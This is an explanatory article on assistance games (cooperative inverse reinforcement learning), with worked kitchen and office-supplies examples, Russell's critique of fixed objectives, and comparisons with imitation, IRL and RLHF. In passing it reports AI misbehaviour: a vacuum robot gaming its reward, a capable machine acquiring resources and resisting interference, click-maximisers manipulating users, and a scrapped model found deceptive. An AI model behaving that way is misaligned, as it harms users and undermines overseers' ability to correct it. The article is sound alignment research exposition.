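# Assistance games: AI systems that help people reach their goals instead of copying them

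## Machines that must learn what a person wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start. The machine and the person receive the same score, so the machine does well by finding out what the person wants and helping with it. Computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell has since proposed it as a replacement for the usual way of building AI systems, in which engineers choose an objective and the machine pursues it. The model also differs from training a machine to copy people, since a good helper often does things the person would not or could not do.

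### A robot with a known goal

A household robot makes someone a hot drink each morning. At any moment the kitchen is in some *state*, which includes whether the water is hot and whether the cup is full. The robot has a few *actions*, such as heating water, grinding beans, steeping a tea bag or waiting. Each action moves the kitchen into a new state, occasionally an unwanted one, such as when the grinder jams. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. For example, the right drink might earn 10 points and the wrong drink none, while each minute of delay subtracts 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "if the water is cold, heat it".

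A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next, so earlier states can be ignored. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) also includes a discount factor γ, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The best policy has the highest expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. *Reinforcement learning* methods look for such a policy by trial and error.

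All of this takes for granted that somebody has written down the reward, and has written down the right one.

### The standard model and King Midas

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this arrangement the "standard model" of AI. People supply the objective and the machine works out the means. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as settled. He also finds it in many fields besides AI. Control theorists minimise a cost function, for example, and economists maximise utility or profit. The model works very well in chess, where the goal is clear and the machine can't do much except play.

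Problems arise when a machine can do many things but its objective covers only some of what people care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up can earn the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced CIRL, gives both examples and opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. If we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

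A badly chosen objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. Russell expects a machine that is capable enough and has a fixed objective to acquire resources and guard against interference, because both help with almost any objective. He offers social media as perhaps the clearest present-day example of technology shaping people. He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay's citation for it is a magazine article that Russell co-wrote, so the example is better treated as an illustration than as proof.

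Russell argues that the founders of AI took a sensible definition of human intelligence and applied it to machines without asking whose objectives were at stake. By that definition, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives. In his view, people are entitled to objectives of their own, but machines are not. Machines should pursue our objectives, which we mostly can't write down.

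### Three principles, and a robot that has to guess

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* turns the diagnosis into three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Under these principles, the machine's objective never changes, but it refers to the person's preferences, which the machine has yet to learn. The machine does not adopt those preferences as its own. A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring coffee without starting to want any itself. Russell compares this set-up to the relationship between an employer and an employee, a standard problem in economics, except that the employee has interests of their own and the robot has none.

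Back in the kitchen, suppose nobody has told the robot whether its owner wants tea or coffee today. The owner's preference is now a part of the state that the robot cannot see, and the MDP has become a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. What the robot can do is keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible preference, and revise it as evidence comes in. From past mornings it starts at 70% for coffee and 30% for tea. Then the owner walks in and reaches for the kettle, passing the coffee maker. Suppose that people who want tea do this 88% of the time, and people who want coffee do it 12% of the time, being half asleep. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed action:

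- tea: 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264
- coffee: 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084

The new probability of tea is its share of the sum, 0.264 / 0.348, or about 76%, so one reach for the kettle has changed the robot's best guess to tea.

A sceptic could reply that uncertainty about the goal changes nothing important, because the robot can simply average over it. At 70 to 30, coffee is worth 7 points on average and tea is worth 3, so give the robot a fixed objective with those numbers and let it make coffee. Russell accepts this for uncertainty that nothing will ever resolve. It fails when more evidence may be on its way. If the robot waits a minute and watches which appliance the owner goes to, it will then pick the right drink 88% of the time, which earns 8.8 points on average, less 1 for the delay. That makes 7.8, against 7 for making coffee straight away. A robot with the averaged objective would never wait: in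 its sums coffee is worth 7 whatever the owner does, and the delay is pure loss. (Waiting stops paying once a minute's delay costs more than 1.8 points, so even an uncertain robot should sometimes just get on with it.)

Russell says his model differs from the standard one mainly in that information about preferences keeps flowing from the person to the machine while it runs. The machine's uncertainty about those preferences also underlies his argument that it has a reason to let people switch it off.

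### Reading goals from behaviour

The figures of 88% and 12% in the robot's calculation come from a *human model*, an assumption about how people's preferences affect their actions. The most common is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people choose better actions more often and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability that a person with preference θ takes action *a* is proportional to exp(β·Q(*a*, θ)), where Q is the value of the action to that person and β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. People act at random when β = 0 and almost never make mistakes when β is very large.

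If the right appliance is worth 2 points more to the owner than the wrong one, and β is 1, the formula gives the 88% and 12% above. If β is 0.5, for a sleepier owner, the same reach for the kettle raises the probability of tea to only 54%. If β is 2, the probability is 96%. The robot sees the same action each time, so any error in its model of the owner causes an error in its belief about what the owner wants. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists Boltzmann rationality as one of the field's three standard models, along with perfect optimality and the related causal entropy maximisation. All three assume that people are optimal apart from some noise, and according to AIhub, they will be wrong in most situations.

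Besides assistance games, engineers have several ways of getting a machine to learn from people.

*Behaviour cloning* doesn't use goals. An engineer collects records of what a person did in each situation and trains a system to do the same, much as one trains a system to label photographs. ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images this way. The method's weakness, as Osa and colleagues explain, is that the learner soon meets situations the demonstrations don't cover.

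*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. A reward can carry over to places where copied actions would not. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that could plan its footsteps on new terrain because its builders had recovered a reward from demonstrations. But behaviour never fully determines the reward, because a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

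Developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score well on that model. To fit the reward model, developers usually use the same Boltzmann rule, applied to a choice between two options.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

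Russell named the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and he and Ng published algorithms for it two years later. Control theorists had studied a closely related problem, called inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

In 2014, Fern and colleagues proposed the hidden-goal MDP, a model close to the assistance game. An assistant helps someone whose goal is an unobserved part of the state, as in the kitchen problem above. But the model treats the person as part of the environment, so the assistant can predict what the person will do, while the person has no reason to behave differently because an assistant is watching.

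CIRL made the person a player to address problems that arise when a robot relies on plain IRL. Part of the problem is easy to fix. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, described this part on the podcast AXRP. A robot watches someone's morning routine, infers a reward, optimises it naively, and ends up washing its own face and trying to drink coffee. The person would like to find the coffee ready after washing. Rewarding the robot for the person's success instead of its own fixes this.

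The deeper problem is that IRL assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is not teaching the robot well. A person who wanted its help in future would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. None of this fits standard IRL. In CIRL it can all be part of the best strategy, because the person and the robot earn the same reward, and some teaching now may increase that reward later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that just performing the task as well as possible is, in general, not the person's best strategy.

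The term "assistance game" came into use later, and its inventors use it slightly differently. In his essay, Russell treats it as the new name for CIRL games. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that CIRL is the simplest case of a broader family. The broader sense is more useful because researchers have since studied people who choose badly, people who don't yet know their own preferences, and several people who want different things.

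Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool, a way to state assumptions and see what follows from them. He said that building the AI of the day as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because the available methods of Bayesian inference could not track uncertainty about goals in a system powerful enough to be a threat. He said this before he left Berkeley for MIT, and the methods have advanced since, but using a model to clarify a problem is still different from knowing how to build a safe machine.

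### Russell's view in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the interview behind The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (7 October 2026), he called perfect alignment unattainable, though he said people suppose that the only solution is to build machines that know exactly what we want and help us get it. He first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He also rejects the idea that alignment is a one-off step, after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

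Giving up on perfect alignment concedes less than it may seem to, because the second of Russell's three principles starts from a machine that does not know what people want, and none of the three requires it ever to know completely. Russell points out in his essay that if we could specify our objectives completely and correctly, the standard model would apply as a special case. Perfect alignment therefore looks like the wrong target as well as an unreachable one, since a developer who believed that a machine had reached it would see no further need for the machine to watch, ask or give way. The vocabulary of alignment came from Russell's own group, though, whose 2016 paper presents CIRL as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem".

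According to InternetUA, Russell criticised the call by Anthropic's leadership for slower development in the interview, and instead proposed compulsory state certification for the systems that companies are building now. Each model would have to be certified before going on the market, as passenger aircraft are.

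## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a reward that only one of the players knows. In the 2016 definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the players are a human, H, and a robot, R. Newer papers often call the robot the assistant. The definition has eight pieces:

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world, which both players see | whether the water is hot, what is in the cup |
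| Aᴴ | the person's actions | reaching for the kettle, speaking, sitting down |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions | heating water, grinding beans, asking, waiting |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how often the grinder jams |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ; only the person sees the actual one | tea or coffee |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, which both players receive | points for the right drink, less any delay |
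| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know | 70% coffee, 30% tea |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much less a later drink counts |

The parameter θ can stand for anything that determines what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task, where θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. θ stays the same for the whole game, so an owner who wants tea doesn't change their mind halfway through.

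The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state. The assistant doesn't see the reward it receives, so its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. Otherwise, a single wrong drink would reveal the owner's preference. Some later papers change the order of play. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), for example, the person moves first in each round, and the assistant sees that move before choosing its own.

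A pair of policies, πᴴ for the person and πᴿ for the assistant, earns an expected total of

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)],

where the average covers the possible values of θ as well as accidents such as the jammed grinder. Both players want J to be as large as possible, and there is no other score on which they could compete.

The shared prior is the most demanding part of the definition. The person knows the assistant's starting probabilities and sees everything the assistant sees, so the person can work out what the assistant believes at any moment, which few owners of a real device could do.

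### When to ask and when to speak up

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that because the players share a reward, they learn, ask and teach whenever doing so raises the total reward. The definition doesn't reward these actions in themselves.

Suppose the right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one now costs 10, because someone has to pour it away and start again. A question costs 1 point for the interruption. The owner answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything. If the assistant gives probability *p* to the likelier drink, its options are worth:

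- making that drink now: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- asking first: 10 − 1 = 9

Asking is better than acting at once as long as *p* is below 0.95. At the start, when the probability of coffee is 70%, acting at once is worth 4 points. After the owner reaches for the kettle, the probability of tea rises to 76% and acting at once is worth about 5.2 points, so the assistant should still ask. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability of tea to about 96%, and then the assistant should make tea without asking.

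The threshold depends on the stakes and on how reliable the owner's answers are. If the wrong drink meant losing 100 points, perhaps because of an allergy, the assistant would keep asking until it was about 99% sure. If the owner is so sleepy that only 90% of their answers are right, a question is worth 7 points instead of 9, and the assistant should stop asking once it is 85% sure. The interruption bothers only the owner, but the assistant counts it in full because they share the reward, which is why an ideal assistant doesn't ask about everything.

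The owner has a reason to speak up, too. If the assistant is 96% sure the owner wants coffee but the owner wants tea, the assistant will make coffee and both players will lose 10 points. Saying "tea" would subtract 1 point but turn that loss into a gain of 9.

### Reducing two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies seems circular. The person's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what the person would have done with other preferences. How much an action changes the assistant's belief therefore depends on the person's whole policy, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a distinctive feature of assistance games.

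Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity with their Theorem 1. For every CIRL game, there is a POMDP with a single decision-maker and |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so doesn't see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "reach for the kettle if you want tea and for the coffee maker if you want coffee". The person, who knows θ, uses the rule to choose an action. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, because after any given history the person's policy is a rule of this kind. The players can also reproduce any coordinator, because each of them sees everything the coordinator sees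 and can work out the instructions alone.

The idea of a coordinator comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) illustrate it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* with two controllers who both see a shared bit. Each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who sees the shared bit can treat its two values as separate problems, each with 16 pairs of rules for acting on the private bits, which leaves only 32 pairs to compare.

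An optimal agent in a POMDP can forget its history and keep only its belief. The game therefore has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ itself. In the kitchen, the assistant can forget that the owner reached for the kettle once it has recorded 76% for tea. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further and let the person's policy depend only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper for this, but in that paper's result the person's policy also depends on the assistant's belief. This matters because an owner who wants tea should speak up if the assistant is about to make coffee and stay quiet if it is about to make tea.

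The reduction works because only one player has private information. In a general team problem, called a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), each member may keep making observations that the others don't see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that with two or more members this problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and in the worst case any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time. MDPs are P-complete, so polynomial-time algorithms can solve them, while POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

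Their proof illustrates the difficulty with a tiling problem. Two agents each see one square of an enormous floor and name a tile for it. The pair is penalized if the two tiles could not belong to the same correctly matched floor. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agree beforehand on a tiling for the whole floor.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that each member of such a team generally has to track what the others believe, including what they believe about everyone else. In a CIRL game, the person already knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant is missing only one fact, which never changes.

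The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules for the person. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| of these rules, and each can be combined with any of the assistant's actions. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, each of them prepares bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing, so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 possible instructions to choose from. With ten recipes, it would have more than four million. Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. But *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get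 arbitrarily close to the best pair, even in much simpler games.

### Two meanings of "solution"

Theorem 1 concerns the *optimal policy pair*, the two policies that together earn the most. This pair is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing it is not the same as solving the game.

The drinks example shows how much that agreement can improve the result. Suppose the owner can now announce a preference unprompted, which loses 1 point, just as a question does. If there is a 70% chance that the owner wants coffee, the optimal pair of strategies is for the assistant to make coffee unless it hears otherwise, and for the owner to speak only when they want tea. This earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 points, compared with 9 from asking. The assistant never asks, because under the agreement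 silence means coffee. But an owner who has never heard of the agreement, and says nothing in the morning out of habit, gets coffee every day, which lowers the average to 4.

Asking first is a *best response*, the policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the other player. Here, the other player is an owner who answers questions but never volunteers anything. Once a designer chooses a fixed human model like this one, the person becomes part of the assistant's environment and the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the result to Shah and colleagues, call it an assistance POMDP. Solving it requires no coordinator or prior agreement.

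Each solution relies on a different assumption about real people. In the optimal pair, the person follows the agreed policy exactly, which requires knowing the assistant's policy and tracking its belief. Malik and colleagues say that the assistant's half of the pair is optimal only if the person always picks the best action, which they consider unrealistic. A best response allows for human mistakes, but only if the model of the person includes the mistakes people actually make. It also assumes that people won't change their behavior once they notice what the assistant does. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real people.

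If each player adapts to the other in turn until neither can improve, they can stop before reaching the optimal pair, as a theorem in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows. In one example, a robot watches a person steer through a practice map, then must choose on its own between a map with lava and one without. Half of the possible people like lava and half dislike it equally strongly, but otherwise they all want the same things. Lava makes no difference on the practice map, where several routes are equally good. If the person picks one of those routes at random, the robot learns nothing from the choice and has no basis for preferring either map. Since the robot ignores the choice of route, the person has no reason to choose differently, so each policy is a best response to the other even though the pair does badly.

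They would do better with a code: one route for people who like lava and another for people who don't. The person gives up nothing by using it, and the robot always chooses correctly. The opposite code works just as well, but if the person uses one and the robot uses the other, the robot chooses the wrong map every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The 2016 paper left such coordination problems to future work. It concludes that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the optimal pair might help to train people as better teachers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat coordination as a separate challenge from computing the best pair, since a person and an assistant without a common language have to learn one by watching each other act.

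The optimal pair is therefore best seen as an upper limit on what a person and an assistant can achieve together. How close a real assistant comes to that limit depends largely on its model of the person.

### How it differs from neighbouring models

The hidden-goal MDP is the model most similar to an assistance game. In the version that *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines, the person's policy is given, along with the states and rewards. The policy assigns probabilities to actions for each state and goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". Finding the assistant's policy therefore means finding the best response to the person's policy. A designer can include whatever habits real users have, as long as those habits don't depend on the assistant's belief.

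Fern and colleagues also show that a problem can be hard even when only the goal is hidden. Hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete even if the outcome of every action is certain, whereas POMDPs are only NP-complete under the same condition. The extra difficulty comes from the person, whose behaviour can still be random. In the cases used in the proof, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological compared with realistic ones, and most people give some sign of what they are trying to do.

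Economists use *principal–agent* models to study relationships like the one between Russell's employer and employee, whose interests differ. The employer, or principal, sets pay so that the employee, or agent, will serve the employer's interests. In the textbook case the agent also has private information, such as how hard they worked, while in an assistance game the principal has the private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from this gap in information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward could program it in. That conclusion depends on designers being able to give a machine any reward they choose. The definition of an assistance game assumes they can, but a machine that came out of training with its own aims would be closer to the economists' employee.

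Hadfield-Menell's thesis keeps the economists' idea that contracts are unavoidably incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance. A reward function has the same gaps. In an example the thesis takes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because strong incentives on what the tests measure draw effort away from what they miss. Human employees fill the gaps in a contract with common sense and social norms, which a machine would have to get from somewhere. Conflicts of interest can also return if the system's designer and its user want different things.

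In *optimal teaching*, a teacher chooses examples with the goal of helping a learner learn as efficiently as possible. In an assistance game, learning happens only as far as it increases the reward. A teacher trying to remove the assistant's uncertainty would keep going even after the assistant was 96% sure that the owner wanted tea. In the assistance game, the owner who wants tea says nothing, because the assistant is about to make it anyway.

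## Copying a person, learning their reward, and assisting them

An engineer can record someone at home for a month and use the same recordings to build an imitator, a reward learner or an assistant. The machines will behave differently because each has a different test of success.

An *imitator* succeeds when it does what the person would have done, whether or not that helps anyone. In each state, its policy πᴿ should give every action about the same probability as the person's policy πᴴ does. A *reward learner* estimates θ from the person's behaviour or answers, then follows the policy that would earn the most reward if the estimate were right. An *assistant* follows the policy that maximizes the shared total J(πᴴ, πᴿ), given how the person behaves.

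Suppose the owner makes a coffee and drinks it at seven every morning. The imitator makes a coffee at seven and copies the motions of drinking it. If its designer has made the owner's reward its objective, the reward learner brings the owner a coffee rather than trying to get one for itself. But it finished learning before it started work, so it makes coffee even on a morning when the owner fills the kettle for tea. The assistant is still learning while it works, so when it sees the owner fill the kettle, it gets out the tea bags.

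### The office-supplies game

To *amplify* a person is to help them achieve more than they would alone. In an assistance game, the amount of amplification is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) − J₀,

where J₀ is the most the person can expect to earn when the assistant does nothing. The amount is negative if the assistant mostly gets in the way. A machine can also amplify someone without understanding them at all, as a dishwasher does.

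Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies that shows where amplification comes from. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what the person made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

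A person working alone makes two of whichever item is worth more. That item is worth 3/4 of a point on average, so the person earns 1.5 points on average. A hypothetical robot that repeated the person's action would double this to 3 points.

A robot that ignores the person can do much better because it makes many more items. On average, an item of either kind is worth half a point, so 90 of one kind are worth 45 points and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot therefore makes the mixed batch, and the total is 51.5.

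A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning assumes an *expert demonstration*, meaning that the person makes the two items that are best in themselves and ignores what the robot will learn from them. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above 1/2, with an average of 3/4. Since the robot will learn nothing more, it should act as if θ were that average, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2. It should therefore make ninety paperclips, which are worth 67.5 points on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. The person's two paperclips add an average of 1.5 points, for a total of 69.0.

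An expert demonstration still leaves out information the robot needs. When the person makes two paperclips, the robot can't tell whether θ is 0.51 or 0.99. If θ is 0.51, the robot makes 90 paperclips worth 45.9 points, when a mixed batch would have been worth 50.

The person can prevent this by making one of each. An expert would do so only at θ = 0.5, where all the options are equally good, so the robot takes it as a sign of indifference and makes 50 of each. If θ is above 1/2, the person's choice is between:

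- two paperclips, followed by 90 more: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- one of each, followed by 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51

One of each is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.51, the person loses 0.02 points on their own two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

That proves the paper's Theorem 3, that in some games an expert demonstration is not the best reply to a robot that expects one. The robot also has no reason to change once it knows the person's policy, since 90 of a kind is still its best reply to two of that kind, and 50 of each is still its best reply to one of each. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium. When θ lies outside the interval, which happens with probability 82/92, the players earn 71.5 on average. Otherwise they earn 51, so the overall average is 69.27.

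A robot that knew θ from the start would make a mixed batch when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and would otherwise make 90 of the better item. The total would then be 69.28, the highest any robot could reach.

| What the robot does | Expected total | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0 |
| Repeats the person's action (hypothetical) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ignores the person | 51.5 | 50 |
| Infers θ from an expert demonstration | 69.0 | 67.5 |
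| Infers θ from a person who takes the robot into account | 69.27 | 67.77 |
| Knows θ from the start | 69.28 | 67.78 |

Most of the amplification comes from the robot's speed, and nearly all the rest comes from inferring the person's goal. Inference adds 17.5 points even when the person makes no effort to teach, and teaching adds another 0.27 points. Theorem 3 shows that an expert demonstration can be suboptimal, though in the paper's example the shortfall is less than half a percent.

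A demonstration can teach more and still lead to a lower total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a person who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. All three actions are equally likely, so a demonstration carries as much information as three possible actions allow. But the total is 68.1, less than an expert's 69.0. At θ = 0.65, for example, this person makes one of each and gets a mixed batch worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 58.5.

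Teaching's small share of the gain depends on the payoffs. Suppose the robot could make 80 of each item instead of 50. After an expert made two paperclips, 90 more would still be worth 67.5, but a mixed batch would be worth 80, so the robot would make the mixed batch whatever the expert did. The total would be 81.5, the same as if the robot ignored the person. If the person instead made two of an item only when each was worth more than 81/92 of a point, the robot could safely make 90 of that item, and the total would rise to 82.3. The whole gain from learning here comes from teaching, though it is less than a point. The players could also miss this gain because, as with the lava maps, the expert and the robot that ignores the expert are each giving the best response to the other.

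### The case for imitation

The robot that repeats the person's action is a weak baseline. A smarter imitator would copy the kind of item but work at its own pace, making 90 paperclips after the person makes two. It would earn 69.0, the same as the robot that infers θ. But someone has to decide that the robot should copy the kind of item and not the number, and that decision is already a guess about what the person wants.

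Imitation also has a safety advantage that the game leaves out. An imitator stays close to behaviour that people have already seen and lived with. A reward learner searches for whatever scores highest on its estimate, so it tends to find plans that the estimate overrates, and more powerful search makes this worse. If one plan in a thousand scores very well only because of an error, a good optimiser will find it nearly every time, while an imitator will come across it about as often as a person would.

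An imitator doesn't need an estimate of the reward at all. It avoids the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and its designer doesn't have to guess how rational the person is. If the sleepy owner reaches for the right appliance 88% of the time, the owner's imitator can simply learn to do so 88% of the time. (It will still drift into situations that the recordings don't cover, and it will copy bad habits along with good ones.)

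Imitators can also outdo the people they copy. Suppose the kitchen recordings note which drink the owner wanted each morning. An imitator that always picks the owner's most frequent action for that drink will choose the right appliance every time, because the owner's mistakes are random and the right choice is the most common one. Combining several people's answers can reduce mistakes in a similar way. If three people each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes. A machine can also work all night, or check its work ten times where a tired person would check once.

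Imitation fails most clearly when a machine has to work alongside the person it copies. Two people carrying a sofa need to take opposite ends, and a perfect copy of the first person would go to the same end. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this objection to coding tools that complete a programmer's text, because the tools predict what the user would do next, while a helper's actions should complement the user's. A designer could instead train the machine on recordings of a human helper, and it would learn to take the other end. But it would also copy that helper's mistaken guesses about what the person wanted.

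Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed *iterated amplification* as a way to take imitation much further. It starts with a person and a model that can answer simple questions roughly as the person would. The person takes a harder question, such as whether a long contract is safe to sign, and splits it into smaller ones, perhaps one for each clause. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers. In the simplest version, engineers then train the model to imitate this whole process, so that it gives in one step the answer the person reached with help. Copies of the improved model then help the person with still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

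The target in each round is what the person would conclude with more help, so nobody has to write down or infer a reward. The scheme works only if people can break hard problems into pieces they can judge, and if small imitation errors don't build up between rounds. Christiano's model is supposed to get its abilities from many small steps that a person could have taken, whereas an assistant in an assistance game can use any ability it has, even if a person couldn't follow each step.

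### Learning and acting together

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple plan for aligning AI that some researchers considered before large language models. The plan was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to recover a reward that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise it. Even then, people saw many problems with this plan, including the ones that led to CIRL.

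One problem with reward learning is that the machine learns first and acts afterwards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares this approach with doing both under a single policy. A reward learner has two separate modules, one that works out what the person wants and one that acts on the result. The result can be a probability distribution over rewards, and the acting module can be cautious about it, for example by planning for a reward near the bottom of the range. But the acting module cannot plan to find out more about what the person wants.

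Reward learning is a restricted form of assistance. It is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, where the person and the robot only communicate in the first phase, and the robot acts without learning anything new in the second. The robot's best policy under these restrictions is to maximise expected reward based on its beliefs at the end of the first phase, which is what a reward learner does. Removing the restrictions can't lower the best achievable total reward, because an assistant can still learn first and act later.

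The office-supplies game nearly has these two phases. The robot watches once, acts once and can't ask anything, so the game, unlike Shah's examples, leaves almost no room for the advantages of a single policy.

In the first, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. Suppose that the crust and the filling each take an hour, that Alice will be home in an hour, and that the right pie is worth 10 points, less 2 for every hour she waits for it. The wrong pie is worth nothing but costs her the same wait. If the three fillings are equally likely, the robot's options are worth:

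- guessing a filling and starting at once: 10/3 − 2 ≈ 1.3
- waiting for Alice, asking her, and then making the whole pie: 10 − 4 = 6
- making the crust, asking her, and then adding the filling: 10 − 2 = 8

To follow the plan worth 8 points, the robot must take an action whose value depends on a question it hasn't asked yet. A reward learner's acting module can't include questions in its plans, and its learning module doesn't account for the crust the robot could make in the meantime.

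Letting the modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, isn't enough, because whenever the acting module takes over, it plans as though no more information will arrive. Once the crust was finished, it would put in a filling without waiting for Alice to get home. Shah said that people often suggested taking turns, so the paper includes it to show why it doesn't work.

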